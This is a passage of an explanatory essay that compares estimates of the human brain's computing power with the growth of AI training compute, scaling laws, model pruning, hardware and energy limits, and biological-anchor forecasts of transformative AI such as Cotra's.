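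| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Copy the chemistry inside neurons as well | 10^25 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Copy the behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain, that is, to run a copy of a particular brain in enough detail that it works as the original did. Participants at a workshop on emulation thought the necessary level of detail lay somewhere between the spiking of neurons and their chemistry, which would require between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. Moravec, Drexler and Carlsmith asked how much computing power it would take to do what the brain does by any method.

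Copying how a brain does a task can take far more computation than matching its performance. Someone who adds two six-digit numbers in her head might take three seconds. A computer that copied the spiking of her neurons at 10^18 FLOP/s would do 3 × 10^18 operations in that time, but a computer that just adds the numbers needs one. Addition is an extreme case, because brains are very bad at it. For seeing or walking, the brain's methods may be close to the best available, and a machine might save much less. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts page noted that a cheap chip from the early 2000s can perfectly emulate the Z80, a processor from the 1970s, while simulating a few large molecules in water takes a powerful computer. The molecules don't compute more than the Z80, so the computing power needed to simulate a system doesn't measure how much the system itself computes.

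Even estimates of the same quantity can differ because of a single input. In 1998 Bostrom assumed that signals cross each synapse 100 times a second and got 10^17 operations per second. In 2017 the physicist Max Tegmark assumed one signal a second and twice as many synapses, and got 10^15. At Tegmark's firing rate, Bostrom's method would also give about 10^15.

The single-neuron research of 2025 and 2026 doesn't provide a new estimate of the whole brain's computing rate. An FCI of 0.38 describes how well one particular network imitates a cell, not how many operations would be enough to replace the cell, so multiplying the index by the number of neurons doesn't give a rate for the brain.

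### What losing neurons does to the estimate

If a person lost 10% of her neurons, and synapses disappeared in proportion, a computing rate of 10^15 FLOP/s would fall to 9 × 10^14. This drop is about 0.05 orders of magnitude (log10 0.9 is −0.046), far less than the uncertainty in the estimates themselves.

| Source of difference | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Losing 10% of neurons | 1.1 | 0.05 |
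| Assuming 100 billion neurons instead of 86 billion | 1.2 | 0.07 |
| Difference between the largest and smallest healthy brains | 2 | 0.3 |
| Uncertainty about the number of synapses | 10 | 1 |
| Uncertainty about the average firing rate | 10 | 1 |
| Uncertainty about FLOP per spike | 100 | 2 |
| Whole range of the mechanistic method | 10,000 | 4 |

A person would have to lose a tenth of her remaining neurons 87 times to go from the top of the mechanistic range to the bottom. Even the twofold difference between healthy people is too small to matter here, and Carlsmith treats all human brains as roughly similar at this level of precision.

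The same calculation also shows that FLOP/s have little to do with ageing. In the macaque study described earlier, neurons from older animals fired more in response to the same current. If a brain's average firing rate rose by 20% with age while its number of neurons fell by 10%, the mechanistic estimate of its FLOP/s would rise by 8% (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08), even if the person's memory had become worse.

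## How AI systems have scaled, and what the brain comparison adds

The computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the number of neurons in any one person's brain has stayed level or fallen slightly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that this computation doubles every 5.2 months and has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. Epoch AI is 90% confident that the annual growth factor is between four and six. Our World in Data uses the same records and finds growth of 4.3 times a year since 2010 for a wider group of notable models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate, at 9.4 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP).

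A larger training run may well exist, because about half of the 1,102 notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, the best estimates are probably right to within a factor of three, and the most speculative only to within a factor of 31.

Developers have increased training compute by using more chips, using better chips and running them for longer. Epoch AI found that training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so more and better chips account for a factor of about 3.6 a year. That is close to the growth of the largest single data centre, which Epoch AI puts at 3.3 times a year since August 2024. The largest is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. The H100, made by Nvidia, was the most widely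 used AI chip in 2023 and 2024 and now serves as a unit of computing power. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations per second counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide.

Parameter counts are harder to follow, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish them for their leading models. The largest published counts are also misleading. Alibaba described a model with 10 trillion parameters, M6-10T, in 2021. In 2022, Chinese researchers tested a training system called BaGuaLu on models with 14.5 trillion parameters, and said it could handle 174 trillion, roughly as many as a brain has synapses. Neither project produced a highly capable AI. Both used a design called mixture of experts, in which each piece of text passes through only a small part of the network. Moonshot's Kimi K2, a much more capable model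 from 2025, has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them at a time.

### Scaling laws

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) measured how much the extra computation improves language models. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and recorded each one's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. (A token is a word or part of a word, and averages about three quarters of an English word.) Loss fell smoothly, in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. By that rule, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. They also advised developers to use most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, they recommended 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as much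 text.

That advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. They fitted this formula for the loss, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

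The 1.69 is the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. The second term is the penalty for too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little data. Two DeepMind models show how the trade-off between parameters and data works.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6 × N × D) | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
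| Penalty for limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in practice too, with nearly the same compute and a quarter of the parameters. Ranking the two models by number of connections, as people rank brains by number of neurons, would have wrongly put Gopher first. Researchers at Epoch AI later found that the published constants fit the original data poorly, but their own fit also gave about 20 tokens per parameter.

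Developers now go well past 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the smallest version of Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 for each parameter. This wastes training compute, but a small model is cheaper to run for millions of users. Since late 2024, developers have also put more computation into reasoning models, which are trained on problems with checkable answers and work through intermediate steps before replying. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability score. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with six a year for models without reasoning. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, above the trend. The loss formula covers none of this because it predicts how well a model guesses text, not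 how well it solves a problem after an hour's work.

### Ten trillion tokens and a hundred million words

A person who hears and speaks 20,000 words a day encounters about 150 million by the age of 20, and a keen reader might encounter several times that, so a reasonable range is 10^8 to 10^9 words. Large models train on 10^13 tokens or more. That many tokens is about 7.5 trillion words, or 7,500 to 75,000 times as many as a person encounters by 20.

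The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that vision alone gives a child more data than the text used to train a language model. If the two optic nerves together carry two megabytes a second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 10^14 bytes, while ten trillion tokens of text at four bytes each come to 4 × 10^13. But successive moments of vision are nearly identical, and children born blind learn to talk and reason without it. Evolution may explain more of why people learn far more from each sentence than language models do, because it gives children brains that already suit the world they have to learn about.

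### A lifetime's neuron loss in days of growth

Suppose a person loses 10% of her neurons between youth and old age, the top of the plausible range for the cortex. Machines would have to grow by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.9, or 1.11, to open a gap of the same size. At fivefold growth a year, that takes log(1.11) ÷ log(5) years, or 24 days. The table repeats the calculation for slower growth and for a loss of 2%, which is closer to the likely figure for the whole brain.

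| What is growing | Growth per year | Days to match a 10% loss | Days to match a 2% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, largest language models | 5 times | 24 | 5 |
| Training compute, notable models | 4.3 times | 26 | 5 |
| Largest data centre | 3.3 times | 32 | 6 |
| World stock of AI chips (2025) | 3 times | 35 | 7 |

The last two rows make the fairer comparison because a neuron count, like a stock of chips, is a standing capacity. Training compute is a total that a developer uses once, and it can rise because a run lasts longer. The answer is about a month with or without neuron loss, so ageing has almost no effect on how fast machines pull away from people.

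These figures do not measure ability. Under Kaplan's scaling law, 11 per cent more compute lowers a model's loss by about 0.5 per cent, which no user would notice.

### How many brains the world's chips would make

Each H100 can do at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 2 × 10^15. Epoch AI assumes chips take three months to install, so the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 should have been running by the end of March 2026. Together they could do 4 × 10^22 operations a second. Dividing that by an estimate of the brain's computing rate gives a number of "brain-equivalents". The three rates used here are the bottom, middle and top of Carlsmith's main range.

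| Assumed rate for one brain | All chips at peak speed | All chips at 30% of peak | Colossus 2 at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 4 billion | 1.2 billion | 300 million |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 40 million | 12 million | 3 million |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 400,000 | 120,000 | 30,000 |

The world's AI chips have as much computing capacity as the brains of half of humanity, or as those of one medium-sized city, depending on the capacity of a single brain, which nobody knows. The stock of chips has probably doubled since March, but that is a small change compared with the ten-thousandfold uncertainty about the brain.

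The hardware figures also have weaknesses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips delivered, whether or not anyone has switched them on, and uses the manufacturers' peak specifications. Eight-bit operations are less precise than those Carlsmith had in mind, and an H100 does only half as many at 16 bits. Operations per second are also not the best measure of a chip for running models, because they leave out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI built an index that includes these, and found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6 times.

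Estimates of how many brains the world's AI chips could match change a great deal depending on whether they consider memory or processing speed. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes. Storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses takes 100 terabytes, so it would take 1,250 H100s to hold one brain's synaptic strengths, even though half of one chip supplies 10^15 FLOP/s. If every H100-equivalent has about that much memory, the world's chips could hold about 16,000 brains. If a brain's learned content instead fits in 100 gigabytes, which is Byrnes's revised ceiling, they could hold 16 million.

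### Hinton's comparison and its opposite

In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, who went on to share the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, suggested that large language models might have a better learning algorithm than the brain does. He told MIT Technology Review that a brain has about 100 trillion connections and the models have a trillion at most, yet GPT-4 contained hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person.

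The same mismatch could instead mean that models are still far too small to match people at everything. If a parameter does roughly what a synapse does, an AI that could do so may need 10^14 or 10^15 parameters. Training a model with 10^15 parameters on 20 tokens per parameter would take 2 × 10^16 tokens and 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP, about 130,000 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

Results from late 2026 are strong evidence against this second view. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In the same month, mathematicians obtained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, with the help of AI. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis by the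 LessWrong writer djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. This work required more than memory, so it's no longer possible to say that small networks know a lot but can't think.

The compute estimate for GPT-6 Astra limits how many parameters it can use on each token. If it used 10^15, at six operations per parameter, 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP would have been enough for only 160 billion training tokens, which is about half of what Gopher had in 2021 and far too few for a model that size. The rule of 20 training tokens per parameter instead gives about 2.8 trillion parameters in use. A mixture of experts could have many more in total, and the compute estimate might be several times too low, but even then the model would not use a quadrillion parameters on each token.

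People are still needed for some work. Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. A defender of the larger figure can still argue that the brain's many synapses provide whatever the models lack, perhaps the ability to learn a job from a few weeks' experience.

Hinton's explanation also has a gap, because GPT-4 had read far more than any person could and so could know more without learning better. The brain's algorithm looks better when measured by how much it learns from each sentence. Hinton himself pointed out in 2014 that a brain has about 10^14 synapses but lives for only about 10^9 seconds, so it has many connections and little experience. Language models have far fewer connections than the brain and far more experience. The two may be good solutions to different problems, in which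 case we can't infer much about how many connections one needs from how many the other has.

### Deleting parts of a trained model

Researchers often remove parts of neural networks, usually to make them cheaper to run, whereas nobody can remove a tenth of a person's neurons to see what happens. In *SparseGPT* (2023), Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh set half the weights in models with about 175 billion parameters to zero, and the models still predicted text almost as well as before. This took a few hours on a single chip and required no retraining. SparseGPT works through a network layer by layer, removing weights that hardly affect the layer's output on sample text and adjusting the remaining weights to compensate. Simply deleting the smallest weights ruins the model well before half of them are gone. Removing weights harmed larger models less than small ones, which fits the idea that big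 networks have more weights than they need.

Later work removed larger parts of models. *REAP the Experts* (2025) reports that mixture-of-experts models, including Kimi K2, wrote code almost as well after half their experts were deleted. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov and colleagues removed up to about half of one model's layers, with a little retraining afterward, before its scores on question-answering tests collapsed.

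Pruned language models lose abilities in the reverse order to ageing people. Jin and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, found that models became noticeably worse at recalling facts once pruning removed more than 30% of their weights, but could still use information supplied in the prompt after losing 60 to 70%. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) similarly reports that the number of weights matters more for stored knowledge than for reasoning. If ageing worked like pruning, old people should forget what words mean while staying quick at puzzles. This is one more reason to doubt that a shortage of neurons causes the decline.

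A few parameters matter far more than the rest. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that removing one particular weight from a model with seven billion parameters makes it produce gibberish. The brain is similarly vulnerable to the loss of its small clusters of dopamine and noradrenaline neurons.

Pruning a neural network is only loosely comparable to losing neurons. Someone who prunes a network removes the most dispensable weights and adjusts the rest to compensate, whereas disease and accidents do not selectively spare the important neurons. Most pruning removes single connections, which is closer to losing synapses than cells. A brain can also keep adapting to damage for years, while a pruned model usually stays as it is. Pruning experiments do show that a trained network can lose a large fraction of its parts with little effect on many tasks, so a small loss of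 neurons need not reduce ability in proportion.

### Where machine growth runs out

Physics sets no ceiling on machines comparable to the brain's, but machines do face other limits over the next decade, and money is probably the nearest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach a trillion dollars a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Leading developers have quadrupled their computing power each year partly because they started with a small share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% at the end of 2025. If they keep quadrupling their computing power each year while the world's stock triples, they will have about 80% within five years, and after that they can grow only as fast as the stock does.

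Sustaining fourfold growth from then on would require total spending to more than double every year, even as chips get cheaper. Spending of a trillion dollars in 2027, doubled every year, would reach 128 trillion in 2034, more than the whole world economy produces now. Epoch AI concludes that such growth could continue only if AI greatly speeds up the economy. It doesn't expect progress to stop otherwise, since constant spending would still add chips every year and the chips would keep improving.

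Growth in the computing power of newly sold chips has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output seems to be rising much faster than that. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly what a million American homes use, takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's total power use at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's. Developers also have limited room to lengthen training runs, because runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and on present trends they will reach that length around 2027.

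The supply of text also limits scaling. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, some 30 times the ten trillion that large models were training on. That is more than enough for a model with a few trillion parameters, but less than a sixtieth of what the 20-token rule would require for a model with 10^15 parameters. Developers can make more data by having models practise on problems with checkable answers, which works well in mathematics and programming but less well where nobody can check the answer quickly.

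Signal delay, one of Bostrom's reasons why brains can't grow much, also affects machines. Chips that train one model have to keep exchanging results, and each exchange takes time however many chips there are. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph calculated that these delays start to waste hardware at around 10^28 FLOP and make training runs above about 10^31 FLOP infeasible with current technology. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is within a factor of 11 of the first figure. At fivefold growth a year, developers would reach that figure in about 18 months and the second in less than six years. Training a model with 10^15 parameters would take 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP, which is more than either figure.

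In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad raises a different objection, that adding hardware may bring diminishing gains in intelligence. In fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly steady improvement. Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 appears to support this strongly, as does Epoch AI's capability score, which each year rises by a fixed number of points while training compute grows fivefold. But METR's measure suggests the opposite, since the length of task that models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, which is faster than compute.

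Both trends describe the same models, so whether returns diminish depends on the scale used to measure capability, and neither points nor hours are a natural unit of intelligence. Better algorithms also contribute to both trends, so neither shows the effect of hardware alone. Thorstad's argument is strongest against people who expect capability to explode simply because computing power is growing exponentially. It gives no reason to expect progress to stop near the human level.

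### Is the brain already close to the limit?

A brain runs on 20 watts. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a data centre uses about twice as much power as its chips, so performing 2 × 10^15 operations a second takes up to about 1,400 watts. The comparison with a brain depends on the brain's computing rate. If it is 10^13 FLOP/s, the H100 performs nearly three times as many operations per joule as the brain. At 10^15 FLOP/s the brain is 35 times as efficient as the H100, and at 10^17 it is 3,500 times as efficient.

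Jacob Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that brains are close to the best that physics allows for their size and power. He said that Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit is too low a standard, because a bit that used so little energy would be too unreliable to use, and because most of the energy in any large computer goes to moving signals along wires. He calculated the minimum energy needed to move a bit a given distance and found that the brain does not use much more than that. If he is right, engineers can't expect to build a machine that does a brain's work on a thousandth of the power.

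Critics mostly disputed Cannell's estimate of the minimum energy needed to send a bit along a wire. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the LessWrong user DaemonicSigil, argues that this minimum is not a law of physics, because it treats a wire as a row of tiny components that each use energy to pass the bit along. Signals in cables and optical fibres don't travel that way. The objection seems correct about the physics, but Cannell's figure may still be a fair guide to wires as thin and slow as axons, which would make it a limit on brains and on machines built like them.

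The dispute is about work per joule, so it has less bearing on how capable AI can become than either side's titles suggest. A gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains, so even a machine no more efficient than a brain could be vastly larger than one.

### One brain, or all of them

That last comparison is between one person and a building that thousands of people designed and paid for. Most versions of the argument from neuron numbers make the same kind of comparison, and it isn't obvious that they should. Individual people have never been able to add neurons, but humanity has added billions of brains, along with writing, universities and computers. Together, these made it possible to design the H100, which no single person could have done alone.

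If a brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, the world's 8.2 billion people together do about 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s, roughly 200 times the peak speed of all AI chips installed by March 2026. The ratio is only two to one if a brain does 10^13 FLOP/s, and 20,000 to one if it does 10^17. If installed AI computing capacity tripled every year, it would grow 200-fold in just under five years, provided that funding continued.

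A single model is also an odd unit for measuring AI, because whoever has trained a model can run many copies of it. We can calculate how many from the arithmetic of training, without estimating the brain's computing capacity. Training on a token takes three times as many operations as producing one, so hardware that trains a model on ten trillion tokens in 90 days could, if it ran as efficiently, produce 30 trillion tokens in the next 90. That is enough for nearly 400,000 copies running continuously at ten tokens a second, about three times the speed of speech.

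Copies of a model can also pool what they learn, which people can't do in the same way. Hinton has stressed this as the main advantage of digital minds. If each of thousands of copies trains on different data, they can combine the changes to their weights, so that every copy gains what the others learned. A trillion parameters at 16 bits each come to 1.6 × 10^13 bits. A fast network link carrying 400 billion bits a second moves that in 40 seconds, while speech, at about 39 bits a second, would take 13,000 years.

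However, 400,000 copies of one model were all trained on the same texts and tend to make the same mistakes, so a second copy often adds little to the first. A university, by contrast, gains from having people who disagree. More copies also don't shorten a clinical trial or a growing season.

The unit of comparison should depend on the question. Someone who wonders whether a machine could do her job should compare one person using her usual tools to one copy of the machine, or a small team of copies, at the same cost. Someone who wonders whether people or machines will have more influence over the future should compare whole societies to whole fleets of machines, and count the people who run the machines on both sides. The mathematical results of 2026 already call for the second comparison. No mathematician had proved the Riemann hypothesis in more than 160 years, so the AI's proof went beyond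 what the whole profession had achieved, not just one person, but the AI had that profession's entire literature to work from.

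## Forecasts that used the brain as a yardstick, and how they fared

### Moravec and Kurzweil

The roboticist Hans Moravec spent thirty years predicting when computers would match the brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) he described how his predictions had changed.

| When | Operations per second | Basis | Hardware he expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | Switching in brains and in circuits | A million linked chips, in about ten years |
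| Late 1970s | 10^12 | The same | A supercomputer, in about 20 years |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10^13 | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | A $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 |
| *Robot*, 1998 | 10^14 | Retina, scaled up by volume | A $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

The first two predictions depended on somebody spending as much on AI as the United States had spent on the Apollo programme or its weapons laboratories, which nobody did. The other two assumed only that computers would keep getting cheaper.

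An excerpt from the later book, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, shows where 10^14 comes from. The retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. Multiplying these gives 10^9 instructions a second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, hence 10^14. Ten years earlier he had scaled up by the number of neurons and used a factor of only 10,000. Neurons in the retina are unusually small, so comparing volumes makes the rest of the brain look bigger. That one change of unit raised the estimate tenfold, although Moravec had learned nothing new about what the brain does. (Some later lists attach the higher figure to the 1988 book.)

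Moravec's hardware forecasts were good. In 2020 a V100 chip cost about $10,000 and did about 10^14 operations a second, ten times what he had predicted for that price in *Mind Children*. His dates for AI were much less accurate. *Mind Children* predicted human-level AI around 2010, when supercomputers would reach 10^13 operations a second. Several supercomputers had already passed that speed by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech did so with 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars, but human-level AI did not follow. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec gave a much later date, 2050, for machines that would start to rival human intelligence.

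Ray Kurzweil's hardware forecast was less accurate. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, quotes his 2001 calculation that a brain does 2 × 10^16 operations a second and that a $1,000 computer would match it in 2023. He expected $1,000 to buy ten billion times as much computing power by 2049, which would require computing power per dollar to double about every nine months for 26 years. At 16-bit precision, matching his figure for one brain takes about 20 H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the price of AI chips at tens of thousands of dollars each, so the real cost was hundreds of times what he expected.

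Kurzweil also predicted human-level AI for the late 2020s, and he may yet be right. But if he is, it will be because companies spent billions of dollars training models in huge data centres, not because a desktop computer matched the brain.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec also made the more modest claim that AI improves at about the rate that researchers get faster hardware. This claim has held up much better than the idea that something special happens when a computer reaches the brain's speed.

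### From running a brain to training one

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, but a neural network has to be trained first, which takes far more computation. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much computation that training would take. Ajeya Cotra wrote the draft report at Open Philanthropy, which also published Carlsmith's work. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

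A biological anchor is a quantity from biology that a forecaster uses to estimate how much computation AI needs. Cotra used six, three of which are versions of the same idea.

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | It takes what one brain does while growing up, plus a penalty for inefficiency | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network (three versions) | A brain-sized network learns the way networks did in 2020 | 10^31 to 10^38 | 65% |
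| Genome | The network runs like a brain but has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | It takes what all our ancestors' nervous systems did | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six were too low.

The neural network anchors matter most. They multiply three numbers:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per training example × number of examples

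For the first number, Cotra took a brain's rate as 10^15 FLOP/s and raised it to 10^16, because network designs in 2020 seemed cruder than the brain's. She also used this figure to estimate the network's size. Typical networks do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and she thought a network could keep up with a person by running 0.1 to 10 times a second. A network doing 10^16 FLOP/s would then have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Her central figure was 3 × 10^14, slightly below her estimate of the number of synapses in a brain.

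Bigger networks need more training examples. With one-second examples, the total came to about 10^31 FLOP. At 10^16 FLOP per second of experience, that is 10^15 seconds, or 32 million years, which is about three seconds for every parameter.

Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty was the length of an example, which she calls the effective horizon. This is roughly how much experience a model needs before it can get useful feedback on what it did. A model that answers customers' phone calls can learn most of the job by predicting the next word, so it may not need examples several minutes long. Running a scientific project might need examples that last months. If each example lasts ten million seconds, or about four months, the total rises from 10^31 to 10^38. Cotra considered lengths from one second to several years plausible.

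The genome anchor treats our DNA as the product of evolution's training. Its three billion base pairs, at two bits each, hold about 750 million bytes, so the model would have very few parameters for the amount of computation it does. Natural selection gets feedback only as animals live and reproduce, so each training example would be very long.

Cotra turned requirements into dates by projecting cheaper hardware, more efficient algorithms and growing budgets. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, roughly estimates that training a model ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take days to months would have cost about a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than all the wealth in the world. If developers eventually spend a trillion dollars on one training run, the price has to fall by a factor of a million, or about 20 halvings. If better hardware and better algorithms each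 halve the price every two and a half years, together they halve it every 15 months. Twenty halvings then take 25 years, which points to 2046.

Cotra combined all the anchors and allowed for uncertainty in each. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Karnofsky's summary gives slightly later dates, with 10% by 2036 and 50% by 2055.

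### A lifetime of computation

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to test, because AI developers have already passed its basic figure. A person has lived for 10^9 seconds at the age of about 32. At Carlsmith's central rate of 10^15 FLOP/s, her brain has by then done

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP.

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and Google's PaLM took 2.5 × 10^24 in 2022. PaLM could explain jokes and solve just over half of a standard set of school maths problems, but it was clearly less capable than a competent adult. Carlsmith's main range for the brain implies lifetime totals of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, and Grok-3's training compute passed the top of that range in February 2025. By then models could write useful programs, but people still had to check their work and manage any long project.

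So doing as much computation as a growing brain does not by itself produce an adult's abilities, and Cotra had not expected it to. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would have cost only about ten million dollars in 2019, and she thought that if so little were enough, somebody would probably have built transformative AI already. She also multiplied the 10^24 figure by about 1,000, to 10^27, because artificial networks seem to learn less efficiently than brains. She then ruled out the lowest values, which raised the median to 10^28.

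Steven Byrnes, whose estimates of human memory appear earlier, objected to both adjustments in 2021. He argued that if nobody has discovered the brain's learning algorithm, we shouldn't expect anyone to have trained an AI with it for ten million dollars. He also thought the factor of 1,000 counted the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith had already converted the brain's work into computer operations. An efficient program might even need fewer operations than a simulated brain. For example, some circuits of neurons do little more than produce a steady rhythm, and a programmer could replace 30 simulated neurons with a single sine function.

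Byrnes explored what would follow if such an algorithm existed, but did not claim that it did. Cotra's penalty looks reasonable for the methods developers actually use. Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to do a brain's work, not how much experience a machine needs to learn it, and large language models train on thousands of times as many words as a person encounters by the age of 20. The low lifetime figure could still matter if someone finds a much better way for machines to learn, but it doesn't indicate when that will happen.

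### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected forecasting AI from any biological quantity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips clearly use energy in very different ways. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation only seems more sensible because we know less about how either would use it to think.

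He thought that the computation AI needs falls as its builders learn more. Brains show only how much evolution needed, using methods unlike ours. Neurons are slow and noisy but compensate by working in vast numbers at once. A chip can do a billion precise operations one after another, so he was confident that a good enough designer could match a human mind with fewer operations than the brain uses.

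Cotra's model assumes that better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that this rate gives absurd results when applied to the past. It implies that someone in 2006 could have built a professional-level Go program with the methods of the time and only 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players a decade later. This was a good criticism, and the rate turned out to be the model's worst error.

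He gave the mixture-of-experts design as an example of a possible new method. He didn't expect it to lead anywhere, but highly capable models such as Kimi K2 now use it. This supports his point that forecasters can't foresee how future systems will use computation. It also supports Cotra's approach, because mixture of experts has reduced the computation needed for scaling without replacing scaling.

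Karnofsky defended the method as a way to set bounds on the date rather than pinpoint it. If computers could do only as much as an insect's brain, a prediction of imminent human-level AI would need very strong evidence. He also thought Cotra's estimate was more likely to be too late than too early, because engineers might find a method that needs much less computation than brute-force training. The 20-watt comparison doesn't invalidate using the brain to set bounds. Extra computation has reliably improved neural networks, so it is a better guide to progress than electricity use, even if nobody knows the right conversion rate between networks and brains.

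### How much the choice of anchor matters

Another weakness is that forecasters can choose among very different anchors. The raw lifetime figure of 10^24 and the evolution anchor's 10^41 are 17 orders of magnitude apart. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra's full distribution covers more than 20. If the computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, grows by a factor of 3.6 each year, crossing 17 orders of magnitude takes 31 years.

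Estimates from a single anchor can also vary widely. For the evolution anchor, Cotra supposed that about 10^21 of our ancestors were alive at any time and that on average each had the nervous system of a nematode worm. At 10^4 FLOP/s per worm over 600 million years, the total is about 2 × 10^41 FLOP. But if simulating each of a worm's 302 neurons takes a million FLOP/s, the generous figure used earlier, the total is about 6 × 10^45 FLOP.

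Scott Alexander replied to this criticism in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). He found that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so using only a brain-sized network trained on examples lasting hours to days would hardly change Cotra's central date. He conceded that this may have been luck. The small difference is also a reason not to give the evolution and genome anchors much credit for the result.

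### What went wrong with the 2050s

Alexander finds that many of the report's assumptions have held up. AI improved mainly through more computation, progress was fairly smooth, and companies built the huge data centres that Cotra's spending forecast implied. But he no longer considers a central date in the 2050s plausible, and says current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022.

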